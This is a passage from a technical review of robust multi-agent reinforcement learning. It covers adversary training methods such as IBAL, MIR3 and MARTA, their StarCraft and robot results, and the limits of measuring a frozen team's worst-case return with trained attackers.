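RoM-Q, from 2021, prepares for each small group of adversaries separately. With neural networks, the simplest way to do this is to draw a scenario at random for each episode. On average, the defenders' updates then follow the gradient of their average return over the scenarios, but the more scenarios there are, the less training each adversary gets. A single adversary network that takes the scenario as an input can share some experience between scenarios, but it still has to learn what is specific to each.

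### Populations of adversaries

Even in a single scenario, defenders trained against only the latest adversary can forget how to resist earlier ones. *Double-oracle* methods prevent this by storing a population of policies for each side. They record the return of every stored defence against every stored attack in a table, and solve the small zero-sum game it describes to get a mixture of policies for each side. Each side then trains a best response to the other's mixture and adds it to its population.

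In the door game, the defender scores 1 for choosing a different door from the adversary. Suppose each population starts with only "left". The defender adds "right", its best response. In the enlarged game the defender always goes right, so the adversary adds "right" too. Both sides now choose a door by tossing a fair coin, and neither can improve, so the method has found the equilibrium of the full game. In finite games, the method always finds an equilibrium if each new policy is a best response, although it may have to add a great many policies first. If training misses the best response, the method can stop before reaching an equilibrium.

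Xue and colleagues use a deep-learning version of this method, called policy-space response oracles, to train a population of message filters against a population of attackers that alter messages. Each filter has a detector, which estimates the probability that a message needs repair, and a reconstructor, which repairs it. The detector learns partly from the team's rewards and partly from labels that mark the altered messages in training. The reconstructor is also trained to leave unaltered messages unchanged, so that a false alarm does less harm.

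The solution is generally a mixture of filters, so the operator has to draw one at random. This is practical for messages because the whole team uses the same filter. With a population of team policies, the members would have to share the result of the draw, so a captured member would know it.

ROMANCE, published by Yuan and colleagues in 2023, also trains a population of attackers but aims for variety rather than an equilibrium. An evolutionary procedure selects attackers based on both how far they lower the team's return and how much they differ from one another. Variety makes the team less likely to prepare for only one kind of attack, but it doesn't guarantee that the population contains the worst attacker.

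### Stronger training attacks

A designer can also base the attack on knowledge of how teams fail. The Wolfpack attack, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the actions of one agent and then attacks others, such as those whose policies changed most in response. It uses a learned model of the environment to choose the moments when an attack would do the most harm. The WALL training method uses this attack.

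*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, targets the links between agents instead of the return. Its training method, IBAL, randomly splits the team into two groups at the start of each episode and disrupts them in two ways:

- **Observations.** It sets to zero the parts of an agent's observation that carry the most information about the other group's actions. In StarCraft these are mostly the entries that describe the other group's units, so the groups can no longer see each other.
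- **Actions.** With some probability at each step, it replaces the smaller group's actions with those that are least informative about what the other group is doing. In a battle between two teams of eight marines, this made the affected marines retreat.

The smaller group has at most half the agents, and the experimenters tuned its maximum size for each map. Whenever the team's average success rate reaches 80%, IBAL multiplies the upper limit on the probability of an action attack by 1.1, so the attack becomes harsher only as the team learns to cope. The team learns with ordinary QMIX, since the attack changes only the training environment.

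The framework's tests cover six StarCraft maps, with five random seeds per method. These are the average win rates over the maps, in per cent:

| Training | No attack | ROMANCE's attack | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One unit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 97 | 68 | 40 | 6 | 25 |
| ROMANCE | 98 | 89 | 64 | 14 | 40 |
| WALL | 98 | 92 | 92 | 14 | 38 |
| IBAL | 99 | 93 | 86 | 86 | 80 |

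Among the attacks tested, IBAL's lead is largest on the one it trained on. Over the other four, which include random disturbances and gradient-based noise in observations, it averages 90% and WALL averages 89%. The test with a disabled unit is better evidence, because none of the four methods trained on it. IBAL won twice as often there as the next best method, probably because its agents had practised fighting without seeing part of their team.

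These attacks are milder than a full takeover by a trained adversary. On the map with eight marines a side, for example, the interaction-breaking attack replaces actions with a probability of only 0.25 per step. An adversary that could learn any behaviour for a captured marine might do more damage than any attack in the table.

IBAL also trains much faster than the other two robust methods. On four of the maps, 10 million training steps took an average of about 56 hours, compared with 47 for ordinary QMIX and 100 each for ROMANCE and WALL. ROMANCE has to train its attackers by reinforcement learning, and WALL uses a large sequence model, whereas IBAL only adds two networks that estimate information.

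### Training for a changed environment

Max-min training can also use an imaginary opponent that changes the environment. In their February 2026 paper, Qu and colleagues adapt *value factorisation*, the approach behind QMIX, to this kind of uncertainty. Value factorisation requires the actions that look best to each agent separately to form the team's best joint action. Preparing all the agents for the same worst environment, as described earlier, preserves this property.

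The size of the set of possible environments depends on a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the opponent replaces the usual next step with anything it likes with probability $\rho$. Qu and colleagues assume that it can send the team to a failure state with value zero, so the learning target becomes

$$r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,\mathbb E\big[\max_{\mathbf a'}Q(\mathbf h',\mathbf a')\big]$$

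This is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor, so this kind of robustness only means giving less weight to later rewards. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$, the team trains exactly as an ordinary team would with a discount factor of 0.891.

The other version lets the opponent move a probability of up to $\rho$ from some outcomes to others, and it does the most damage by taking that probability from the best outcomes. Suppose the next state is worth 10 or 4 with equal probability, and $\rho=0.1$. The usual average is 7. The simpler opponent reduces it to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. This one reduces it to 6 by moving a probability of 0.1 from the outcome worth 10 to one worth 0.

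Qu and colleagues trained controllers for a building's heating and cooling and tested them in a different climate and season. With the second version, the normalised reward rose from 0.44 to 0.63 for the simplest factorisation, which adds up the agents' values, and from 0.48 to 0.52 for QMIX. The QMIX gain is smaller than the standard error of either result over five runs. In StarCraft, with noise in the enemies' observed positions, the win rate rose as $\rho$ increased, then fell as the teams became too cautious.

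Covering takeovers as well would make the team too cautious. A marine that runs away instead of shooting can produce a next state that shooting never would, so the set may need $\rho=1$. At that value the simpler target reduces to the immediate reward $r$, and the team stops planning ahead.

### Penalising dependence on history

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* proposes training a team without an adversary. Its method, MIR3, penalises the team for how strongly its actions depend on what its members have observed. A team member under an adversary's control can influence the others only through what they observe, so defenders that react less to their observations should be harder to mislead.

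The *mutual information* between the histories $\mathbf h$ and the joint action $\mathbf a$ measures this dependence:

$$I(\mathbf h;\mathbf a)=H(\mathbf a)-H(\mathbf a\mid\mathbf h)$$

The entropy $H(\mathbf a)$ measures how unpredictable the action is to someone who doesn't know the histories, and $H(\mathbf a\mid\mathbf h)$ measures how unpredictable it is to someone who does. The mutual information is zero for a marine that always attacks, and also for one that ignores its history and tosses a coin. For a marine that always attacks after half of its histories and always retreats after the other half, the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

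MIR3 replaces each reward $r_t$ with

$$r_t-\lambda\,I(\mathbf h_t;\mathbf a_t)$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Any cooperative learning algorithm can then use the new reward. The paper offers two interpretations of the penalty. It acts as an *information bottleneck*, which makes agents use only as much of their history as the task requires. It also keeps each policy close to the actions that are useful in general, such as approaching and attacking enemies, so that a disturbed history pulls it less far away.

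Calculating the mutual information exactly is impractical, so MIR3 uses an estimator called CLUB. A network $q(a\mid h)$ learns to predict an agent's action from its history. The estimate compares its predictions on real pairs of history and action with its predictions on shuffled pairs:

$$\hat I=\mathbb E_{\text{real}}\big[\log q(a\mid h)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{shuffled}}\big[\log q(a\mid h)\big]$$

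If $q$ is accurate, $\hat I$ is at least as large as the true mutual information. MIR3 adds up the agents' estimates. Because the agents act on separate histories, their individual mutual informations sum to at least the team's, so the penalty uses an upper bound on the team's mutual information.

The error can be large for policies that are almost deterministic. Suppose the marine in the example follows its history with probability 0.999. The mutual information is still about 0.69, but the estimate is about 3.4, because half the shuffled pairs contain an action to which the network assigns almost zero probability. The estimate grows without limit as the policy approaches certainty.

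### From an inference problem to the penalty

The paper derives the penalty from *control as inference*, which treats the choice of a policy as the problem of matching a probability distribution. It imagines an ideal distribution over episodes in which each episode's probability is its usual probability under the environment's dynamics times $\exp(\sum_t r_t)$. An episode that earns 2 more points gets an extra factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The team should make its own distribution over episodes as close as possible to this ideal. The dynamics are the same in both distributions and cancel, which leaves the objective

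$$J^0(\pi)=\sum_t\mathbb E\big[r_t+H(\pi(\cdot\mid\mathbf h_t))\big]$$

so the team earns reward and also benefits from keeping its actions random. Let $J^\phi$ be the same quantity in threat scenario $\phi$. The full objective adds the average worst case:

$$J(\pi)=J^0(\pi)+\mathbb E_{\phi\neq\mathbf 0}\big[\min_{\pi_\alpha}J^\phi(\pi)\big]$$

In principle, the attack terms could come from normal episodes, with extra weight on the actions an adversary would prefer. MIR3 never calculates these weights. Instead, the paper argues that

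$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\sum_t\mathbb E_{\text{normal}}\big[r_t-\lambda\,I(\mathbf h_t;\mathbf a_t)\big]$$

and maximises the right-hand side, which involves only episodes without an attack. The proof has three steps:

1. **Describe the adversary.** Defenders take an action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q)$, where $Q$ is its value to the team, and the adversary with a probability proportional to $\exp(-Q)$. The logarithms of the two policies are then opposites, apart from a constant. This lets the proof express the attack terms through the policies that actually produce the actions under attack.
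2. **Remove the attack.** The proof assumes that histories are uniformly distributed when averaged over all attack scenarios, and drops the rewards earned under attack. What remains is the normal reward plus $H(\mathbf a\mid\mathbf h)$ minus $H(\mathbf a)$.
3. **Recognise the penalty.** The difference between these two entropies is $-I(\mathbf h;\mathbf a)$. The weight $\lambda$ comes from rescaling the reward.

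The paper acknowledges that histories may not be uniform and that the bound can be loose. The last step also has a gap, because the proof takes $H(\mathbf a\mid\mathbf h)$ from normal episodes and $H(\mathbf a)$ from episodes under attack, but their difference is a mutual information only if both come from the same distribution. Dropping the rewards under attack is valid only if they cannot be negative. The second step also assumes that log-probabilities are never positive, which is true for discrete actions but can fail for continuous ones, such as those of the rendezvous robots.

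### What the bound says about the worst case

The inequality has a much simpler proof in StarCraft, where actions are discrete and rewards, entropy and mutual information are never negative. The normal part $J^0$ is therefore at least the normal reward, which is at least the normal reward minus any penalty, and the attack part is at least zero. This proof requires no assumptions about histories or the adversary's behavior.

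It also shows that the bound doesn't indicate how large the worst-case return is. Suppose two teams both earn 20 in normal play and have a total penalty of 2. The bound is 18 for both, and the normal reward alone satisfies it, even if an adversary can reduce one team's return only to 19 and the other's to 0.

Choosing a suitable penalty weight does not help. The inequality holds for every $\lambda\ge0$ and is tightest at $\lambda=0$, where the right-hand side is the normal reward and MIR3 reduces to ordinary training. Choosing $\lambda$ to raise the lower bound would therefore mean using no penalty. A useful guarantee would limit how much the return falls when a member turns hostile. The size of that drop depends on the task as well as the policy, since no penalty can help three marines win a battle that needs four.

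The penalty also depends only on histories that occur in training. In the two-round game from the previous section, one defender always relied on its teammate and another relied on it until betrayed. With a loyal teammate, both always rely on it, so they have the same reward and zero mutual information. MIR3 scores them equally unless random exploration produces something like a betrayal, although one guarantees an average of 42 and the other 45. How a MIR3 team reacts to a hostile teammate therefore depends on how its networks generalise beyond their training, which only experiments can show.

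### Six battles and ten robots

The experimenters compared MIR3 with M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE and RoM-Q on six StarCraft tasks, and trained new adversaries against each frozen team. MIR3 earned more reward under attack than all of them on every task, whether built on MADDPG or QMIX, although M3DDPG and ROMAX work only with MADDPG. It also did best when the adversary controlled two team members, and it did not lose reward when there was no attack.

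The recorded battles suggest why. On 4m vs 3m, MADDPG teams again followed the captured marine and died without shooting. The other robust teams trained with MADDPG rarely followed it, but they no longer concentrated their fire on one enemy. MIR3 teams ignored the captured marine and still concentrated their fire on one enemy. With nine marines against eight, every method did worse, and even MIR3's marines sometimes shot at different targets.

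Teams trained with QMIX were generally weaker under attack. The experimenters suspect this is because QMIX relies on the assumption that every agent contributes positively to the team, which is false once one of them is hostile.

In the simulated rendezvous task, MIR3 robots chased the captured robot when it fled, although they had never encountered an adversary. Robots trained by M3DDPG, RoM-Q and ERNIE gathered tightly and then moved towards it together, too slowly to reach it. In the test with ten physical robots, the MIR3 robots did not chase the captured robot, but they gathered without being drawn away. Their average reward was 14.29% higher than that of the best competing method. MADDPG failed completely in the physical test, and the adversary misled one or more robots in the other teams.

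MIR3 adds little to the cost of training. These are the average times per training epoch with MADDPG as the underlying algorithm, in seconds:

| Method | StarCraft | Rendezvous |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| MIR3 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| ERNIE | 0.40 | 1.57 |
| M3DDPG | 0.41 | 2.16 |
| RoM-Q | 0.42 | 2.43 |
| ROMAX | 0.48 | 2.82 |

The StarCraft times vary by 0.11 to 0.16 seconds, about as much as the methods differ from each other. The time saving is clear in the rendezvous task, where the other robust methods took 2.5 to 4.5 times as long as MIR3.

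The penalty weight needs careful tuning. On 4m vs 3m, weights up to 0.0005 made the team more robust and slightly improved its normal play. Above 0.0005, both normal and robust performance collapsed, which the experimenters attribute to the agents no longer being able to use their histories.

The effect is surprisingly large for such a small weight. A marine on this map has nine actions, so its true mutual information cannot exceed $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. For four marines and a weight of 0.0005, the true penalty is at most 0.0044 per step, or 0.66 over the longest episode of 150 steps. By comparison, the maximum reward is 20, if the experimenters scaled it as Li and colleagues did in their Bayesian-game paper. CLUB tends to overestimate the information in nearly deterministic policies, which may explain why the penalty was so much stronger in practice.

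Tuning also used an adversary, because the experimenters compared weights by how well the teams withstood worst-case attacks, on a map that was also one of the test tasks. A designer without an adversary to test against would not know which weight to choose.

According to the paper, MIR3 should lose its advantage in tasks with one or very few threat scenarios, where explicit max-min training can prepare for each one properly. But 4m vs 3m with one captured marine has only four scenarios, and MIR3 still beat its competitors there. This suggests that the competing methods were weak even where they should have done well. The comparison did not include EIR-MAPPO, the max-min method that came close to the maximum reward on the same map. The 2026 tests of IBAL, ROMANCE and WALL did not include MIR3.

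## Measuring the worst case of a frozen team

Any comparison of robust teams depends on the attackers in the test. Researchers can rarely calculate a team's worst-case return, so they estimate it by training an attacker against the frozen team and recording how far the return falls.

### The standard test

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* follows much the same procedure as Li and colleagues' Bayesian-game paper:

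1. Train the team from five random seeds, which gives five teams per method.
2. Freeze the parameters of every team.
3. Pick a threat scenario and train a new adversary to minimise the return of one particular team.
4. Measure the team's average return against that adversary.
5. Repeat for the other scenarios and teams, and report the mean with a 95% confidence interval.

With one compromised member in a team of $N$, this takes $5N$ attacks per method. For nine marines, that means 45 separate training runs.

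The confidence interval accounts for variation between teams and between attacked members, but not for the possibility that the attackers trained badly. If all 45 attackers miss the same weakness, the interval can be narrow while the mean is far too high. The 45 results also come from only five teams, so an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

Sampling the scenarios adds another error. When the experimenters test only five of the ten possible pairs of marines, they miss the most harmful pair half the time.

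### Why a trained attacker gives only an upper bound

Let $\hat\alpha$ be the adversary that training produced. The team's worst-case return is the minimum over all adversaries, so

$$W(\pi)=\min_\alpha V(\pi,\alpha)\;\le\;V(\pi,\hat\alpha)$$

The test therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case return. If the true worst case is 2 and the attacker only gets the return down to 6, the experimenters report 6. Running more test episodes makes that estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 2.

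A weak attack can also lead to ranking two teams in the wrong order. Suppose a second team has a true worst case of 4, and its attacker finds it. The first team then ranks higher, 6 to 4, although its true worst case is only 2. This can happen if one training method produces weaknesses that are harder for an adversary to learn to exploit. For example, if a team collapses only after a long and exact sequence of hostile actions, an adversary that learns by trial and error may never complete the sequence and receive the reward.

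Since every attack gives an upper bound on the team's worst-case return, experimenters can run several and keep the lowest result. They might vary the adversary's starting weights and learning algorithm, or add simple scripted adversaries and adversaries trained against other teams. However, if each result is an average over only a few episodes, the lowest one is partly luck and can fall below the team's true average return against that attack. Experimenters can avoid this bias by choosing the strongest attack on one set of episodes and measuring the team's return against it on another.

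### Exploitability

A low worst-case return does not show that the team is badly trained, because some tasks are hopeless once a member turns hostile. *Exploitability* measures how far the team falls short of the best guarantee that any team could achieve, $v^*$:

$$E(\pi)=v^*-W(\pi)$$

If $v^*$ is 7 and the team's worst-case return is 2, its exploitability is 5. The weak attack above would give an estimate of 1. A trained attacker therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability, and *Adversarial Policies* describes its own attacks this way.

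*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) uses the same word for $-W(\pi)$, without $v^*$. Both definitions rank teams in the same order, because $v^*$ is the same for every team on a given task. But under the paper's definition, a score of zero no longer means the policy is the best possible.

In a symmetric two-player game without draws, the best guarantee $v^*$ is to win half the time. Cooperative tasks have no such reference point, and for large teams neither $W(\pi)$ nor $v^*$ can be computed exactly in practice. Finding $W(\pi)$ exactly means solving the adversary's POMDP or Dec-POMDP, and finding $v^*$ is FNP-hard even in one-shot games. Researchers could use the highest return measured for any known team in place of $v^*$, but this could be too low if a better team exists, or too high if the attack on that team was weak.

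An upper bound on exploitability requires a lower bound on the worst-case return, and a failed attack cannot provide one. Liu and colleagues prove such a bound for an attacker with partial control of another agent. At each step the attacker controls that agent with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise the agent follows its normal policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim's return changes by at most

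$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ the return cannot exceed 100, so this bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.005.

A direct argument gives a tighter limit. Until the attacker first gains control, the episode runs exactly as it normally would, so the victim can lose only the rewards from that step onwards. Averaging over when this happens limits the loss to

$$\frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\epsilon)}$$

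With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the victim loses at most about 50 out of a possible return of 100. When the adversary has full control ($\epsilon=1$), the bound rises to 100, so it guarantees nothing. A guarantee against a complete takeover therefore has to use knowledge of the particular task and team.

### The opponent that never stood up

*Adversarial Policies* shows how much ordinary tests can overrate a frozen policy. Its victims were simulated robots in two-player contests. Their developers had trained them for 680 to 1,360 million time steps by *self-play*, in which a policy trains against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for just 20 million steps, with a reward that depended only on whether it won or lost. They repeated the training with five random seeds, kept the best adversary and tested it over 1,000 games.

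In one contest, a runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the games. The adversary won 86% by lying on the ground in a contorted position, which made the runner fall over without being touched.

To find out why, the experimenters replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a constant. This "blind" runner won 99% of its games against the adversary but now lost 78% of its games against the ordinary blocker. The adversary had been winning by misleading the runner through what the runner saw, much as the deserting marine misleads its teammates.

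Simple tests did not reveal the victims' weakness. In the same contest, an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of the games. The random opponent also produced activity in the victims' networks nearly as unusual as the adversary did, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the runner. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, concludes that policies with strong average results can have an extremely poor worst case. He adds that people would struggle to find that worst case by hand, because the adversaries do not look like difficult opponents.

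Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the original had, this time by tripping it. The retrained runner could also no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. Mixing ordinary games into the retraining helped, but the ordinary blocker still won 57% of the time, up from 48% before retraining.

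The same experiments show that a newly trained adversary can miss the worst case. In sumo contests between humanoid robots, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than ordinary opponents won. A tester who ran only the new adversary would have overestimated the robustness of those two victims.

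Adversaries also did much worse in sumo contests between four-legged robots, where 15 of the numbers the victim observes describe the opponent's joints, instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that victims are more vulnerable when the opponent controls more of what they observe. The two kinds of robot also differ in how they move and balance, so the comparison does not show that the number of inputs caused the difference.

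Later work found similar weaknesses in programs that play the board game Go. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that adversaries trained against programs in the style of AlphaGo, which beat human champions, won more than 77% of their games. The same adversaries lost to ordinary human enthusiasts. An adversary may be useless against everyone except the victim it trained against, so general playing strength is a poor way to choose an attacker for a test.

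### How much the attack method matters

The victims in those contests were single agents, and the attacker could usually see the whole game. Ma and colleagues attack frozen teams with an opposing team that sees only part of the state, because of distance, obstacles or restricted areas. A single policy trains poorly here because what an attacking agent sees keeps changing.

SUB-PLAY trains a separate policy for each number of victims an attacking agent might see. Against three victims, each attacking agent learns four policies, for seeing none, one, two or all three. Some of these situations are rare and would provide little training data, so the method shares some of the recorded experience between situations with similar numbers of visible victims. During the attack, the agent counts the victims it can see and switches to the matching policy.

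In two simulated games, SUB-PLAY did more damage than Gleave and colleagues' 2019 attack. Retraining the victims against SUB-PLAY did not stop it, and fine-tuning them or letting them switch among several policies reduced its effect only moderately. Testing the same victims with only the older attack would have overstated their robustness. The standard test may also overstate robustness, because a captured team member, too, sees only part of the state.

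The hardness results for computing a Nash equilibrium concern the most difficult games, and a particular team may still be close to its best guarantee. These results therefore do not prove Ma and colleagues' claim that deployed teams must be exploitable.

The measured worst case can also depend on the attacker's reward. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies bystanders that take no part in the victims' task and affect them only through the shared environment. The attacker cannot see the victims' reward or the full state, so it trains on two signs of failure, damage to the victims and delays to their task. A recurrent network estimates both from what the bystander observes.

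The attack cut the victims' win rate by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps, and by 80% and 40% in two driving scenarios. Peng and colleagues then attacked the same victims with a traditional reward model and with their own. These are the average falls in win rate, in per cent:

| Task | Traditional reward model | New reward model |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, map 8m | 20 | 80 |
| StarCraft, map MMM | 15 | 80 |
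| StarCraft, map 6h_vs_8z | 90 | 90 |
| Driving, motorway | 25 | 90 |
| Driving, intersection | 30 | 45 |

On the map 8m, an experimenter using the traditional reward would have concluded that the victims were fairly robust. Attackers also trained faster with the new reward. With two adversaries, the attack converged after 2 million episodes instead of 18 million, so stopping an attacker's training early can also make a large difference to the measured robustness.

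In the action-adversarial Dec-POMDP, only team members can turn hostile, so its threat scenarios don't cover bystanders. A team could pass the standard test in every scenario and still lose to an agent outside the team.

### Training adversaries and new adversaries

A defence can also appear to work because its designers test it on the attacks it trained against. In an appendix, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* reports that M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE and RoM-Q all achieved good returns under their own training attacks but failed against newly trained adversaries.

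RoM-Q prepares for each group of adversaries separately. New adversaries lowered its return further, which shows that its training adversaries were not best responses to the final team, since a best response would already have lowered the return as far as possible. The experimenters give the same explanation. The other three methods prepare for small shifts in actions or observations, so their failure is mostly another case where robustness to one kind of disturbance did not carry over to another.

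Any designer who trains against adversaries can run this check. If the team performs much worse against a new attack than against the last training attack, the training adversaries were weak. A small drop is less conclusive, because two adversaries that use the same learning algorithm may miss the same weakness. MIR3 trains without an adversary, so it can't be checked this way, and confidence in it depends entirely on the attackers in the final test.

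### When a script beats the trained attacker

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) tested frozen teams against both a newly trained attacker and a very simple script. Six agents play for 100 steps. At each step, one unit of a resource is available, and every agent either claims it or yields. A single claimer gets the whole unit, while two or more claimers split a fraction $1-c$ of it and the rest is wasted. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has collected the least so far.

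The team tries to share fairly, and a free-rider tries to collect as much as it can. The team has to contest the free-rider's claims without wasting the resource when everyone cooperates. Savcı trained teams against a growing pool of free-riders, froze the teams, and trained a new free-rider against each frozen team. The score $\rho$ is the free-rider's share of everything delivered, divided by its fair share of one sixth. It is 1 if the split is fair and 6 if the free-rider takes everything.

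| Waste $c$ | Newly trained free-rider | Script that always claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

The columns come from different training runs, but the trained free-riders' scores were consistent when Savcı repeated the training. The trained free-rider exploits the team least at $c=0.9$, the same value at which the script exploits it most.

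The trained free-rider had learned that the team punishes claims. It claimed almost nothing in the first three quarters of an episode, then claimed in about 65% of the steps in the last quarter, when little time remained to punish it. The scripted free-rider ignores punishment. Savcı concludes that the training deters free-riders that adapt but does not make the team immune to one that keeps claiming despite punishment.

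Part of the gap may instead arise because the free-rider trained to maximise the amount it collected, whereas $\rho$ measures its share. At $c=0.9$, the team still delivered about 96 of the 100 units, of which the trained free-rider took a fifth, or about 19. If exactly one teammate contested a free-rider at every step, the free-rider would collect only 5 units, but this would be half of the 10 that remained after the waste, so $\rho$ would be 3. This free-rider would do much worse than the trained one on the training objective.

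It is far more harmful to the team, because the other five agents collect 5 units between them instead of about 77. Training an attacker to minimise the team's return would therefore have strongly rewarded continued claiming. Testers should train the attacker on the quantity they report, and they can add a few scripts with almost no extra effort. Savcı's final audit reports the worse of the two scores.

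A good score may also hold for only one team size. When Savcı ran a team of 24 on the policy trained with six agents, a lone trained free-rider reached a $\rho$ of 8.8 at $c=0.9$. It took more than a third of everything delivered, although its fair share was about 4%. In a larger team, one free-rider is a smaller part of what each agent observes, so the others take longer to start contesting it.

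### Searching for bad starting positions

A frozen team's return also depends on the state in which an episode begins. A standard test averages over starting states, so a rare but disastrous one hardly affects the result. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search for such states in teams that are not under attack.

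DisQ applies to agents that each estimate their expected return. Since the agents share a reward, their estimates for the same state should roughly agree. If one agent expects 100 and another expects 20, they may be about to act on incompatible plans. DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents and runs an episode only if the total exceeds a threshold. By default, the threshold is the level that 90% of 25 trial episodes stay below. Checking a starting state takes one calculation per agent and no simulation.

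An episode counted as a failure if its return fell within roughly the lowest 5% of returns under random testing. In one task, an agent that cannot move has to direct another agent to the right landmark. When these agents were trained separately, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes. DisQ, combined with a genetic algorithm that proposes starting states, found 1,008 in 4,444 episodes, or about 23%. This combination helped little in a coin-collecting task with separately trained agents, where the starting state hardly affects the outcome.

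DisQ misses problems that emerge later in an episode. Disagreement between agents is also not always a mistake, because agents with different partial views can correctly expect different returns. For example, a marine that sees an ambush should expect a lower return than a teammate that does not. Testers could still use the method to make attack tests more demanding by training and evaluating some adversaries from starting states in which the team already coordinates badly, since an attacker that can choose when to strike will prefer those states.

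## Adversaries whose aim is not the team's loss

In the zero-sum model, the adversary gains exactly what the team loses. A thief who takes control of a warehouse robot may instead want it to carry goods out of the building, and a robot with a burnt-out motor has no aim at all. Designers can still use the model to compute a guarantee that holds whatever the compromised members are trying to do.

### A guarantee against any motive

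Let $\pi^*$ be a maximin policy, the defenders' policy with the highest worst-case return $\underline v$. For every adversarial policy $\alpha$,

$$V(\pi^*,\alpha)\;\ge\;\min_{\alpha'}V(\pi^*,\alpha')=\underline v$$

This inequality does not depend on the adversary's objective. If the guarantee is 5, the team's expected return is at least 5 whether the adversary is a thief, a free-rider, a jammed wheel or an attacker who only wants to hurt the team.

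The guarantee requires the policy to be maximin, or at least designers to know its worst-case return. Tests give only an upper bound on that return. If the attackers in a test lowered the return to 5 but the true worst case is 2, a thief could unintentionally lower it to 3.

The guarantee also depends on the adversary staying within the powers the model gives it. It no longer holds if an attacker captures three robots when the designers allowed for two, or sends a bystander into the team's path.

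Designers who average over threat scenarios get a guarantee only for that average, so the adversary's motive matters because it affects which scenario occurs. A thief will take the robot nearest the exit, which may be the one whose loss would hurt the team most. In the earlier example with three agents, policy A averaged 6 over the scenarios but returned 0 whenever the adversary controlled agent 3.

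The guarantee also covers only what the reward measures. A captured robot that does its job while filming the building for burglars does not reduce the team's reward.

### The cost of preparing for the worst

Suppose policy X returns 5 in the worst case and 6 under ordinary faults, while policy Y returns 4 and 9. If a fraction $q$ of all compromises are worst-case attacks and the rest are ordinary faults, the average returns are

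$$\text{X: }5q+6(1-q)=6-q\qquad\qquad\text{Y: }4q+9(1-q)=9-5q$$

X and Y are equal at $q=¾$, so Y is better unless more than three quarters of compromises are worst-case attacks. At $q=0.1$, Y averages 8.5 and X averages 5.9. A designer who looks only at the worst case chooses X at every value of $q$. X is still the right choice for an operator who cannot accept an expected return below 5 even in the worst case, for example because the robots are holding up a heavy load.

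Conservatism can lower a team's score even when there is no attack, and the size of the loss varies a lot from task to task. Kazari and Dán tested EIR-MAPPO, the max-min method of Li and colleagues, on four tasks without an attack. In a foraging task with five agents, it scored 0.59 on a normalised scale, while ordinary MAPPO scored 0.97. In the other three tasks the difference was at most 0.02, and Li and colleagues had found no such loss in their own foraging task with four agents.

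### Faults that follow no plan

Mguni and colleagues study tolerance to faults such as stuck actuators and corrupted control modules, which can be catastrophic but are not strategic. They argue that agents become too cautious when trained against an adversary that acts at every step and whose objective is the exact opposite of the team's. A team that expects constant sabotage learns not to rely on any of its members, even though most real faults happen when they do little harm.

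Their method, MARTA, makes the training adversary selective. The Switcher, which decides when a member fails and which one, pays a cost $c$ for every step with a fault. It therefore tries to minimise

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t+c\,\mathbf 1[\text{fault at step }t]\big)\Big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 during a fault and 0 otherwise. Suppose $c=1$, and a vehicle that stalls for one step costs the team 3 at a junction but only 0.2 on an empty road. The Switcher then causes stalls only at junctions. In a simulated traffic task it did concentrate its faults at intersections and at the entrances and exits of the map. A second version has no cost but limits the Switcher to a fixed number of faults.

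When Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to QMIX, the final return with malfunctioning team members rose by 11% in the traffic task, 21% in a pursuit task, 45% in foraging and 115% on a StarCraft map with three marines. Each figure comes from only three random seeds, and some results vary a lot. For example, on the same StarCraft map with another underlying algorithm, the baseline averaged 2.57 with a standard deviation of 3.14.

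In a further comparison, MARTA and EIR did about equally well when one fixed member was prone to faults, and MARTA did better when any member could fail at any step. But EIR assumes that the same member stays compromised for the whole episode, so the second test includes failures that EIR does not model. That result does not show that EIR's assumption about the adversary's motives was too pessimistic.

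A proponent of the zero-sum model can reply that MARTA keeps the model's central assumption, because the adversary that controls the faulty member still receives exactly the negative of the team's return. Limiting the number of faults restricts what the adversary can do but doesn't change its objective, as with the force limit in Pinto and colleagues' walker experiments.

The version with a cost is formally not zero-sum, because the Switcher incurs a cost $c$ that the team does not receive. But the update rule in the convergence proof adds $c$ to the value whenever a fault begins, so it solves a zero-sum game whose payoff is the team's return plus the Switcher's costs. As $c$ approaches zero, this game becomes the classic robust game.

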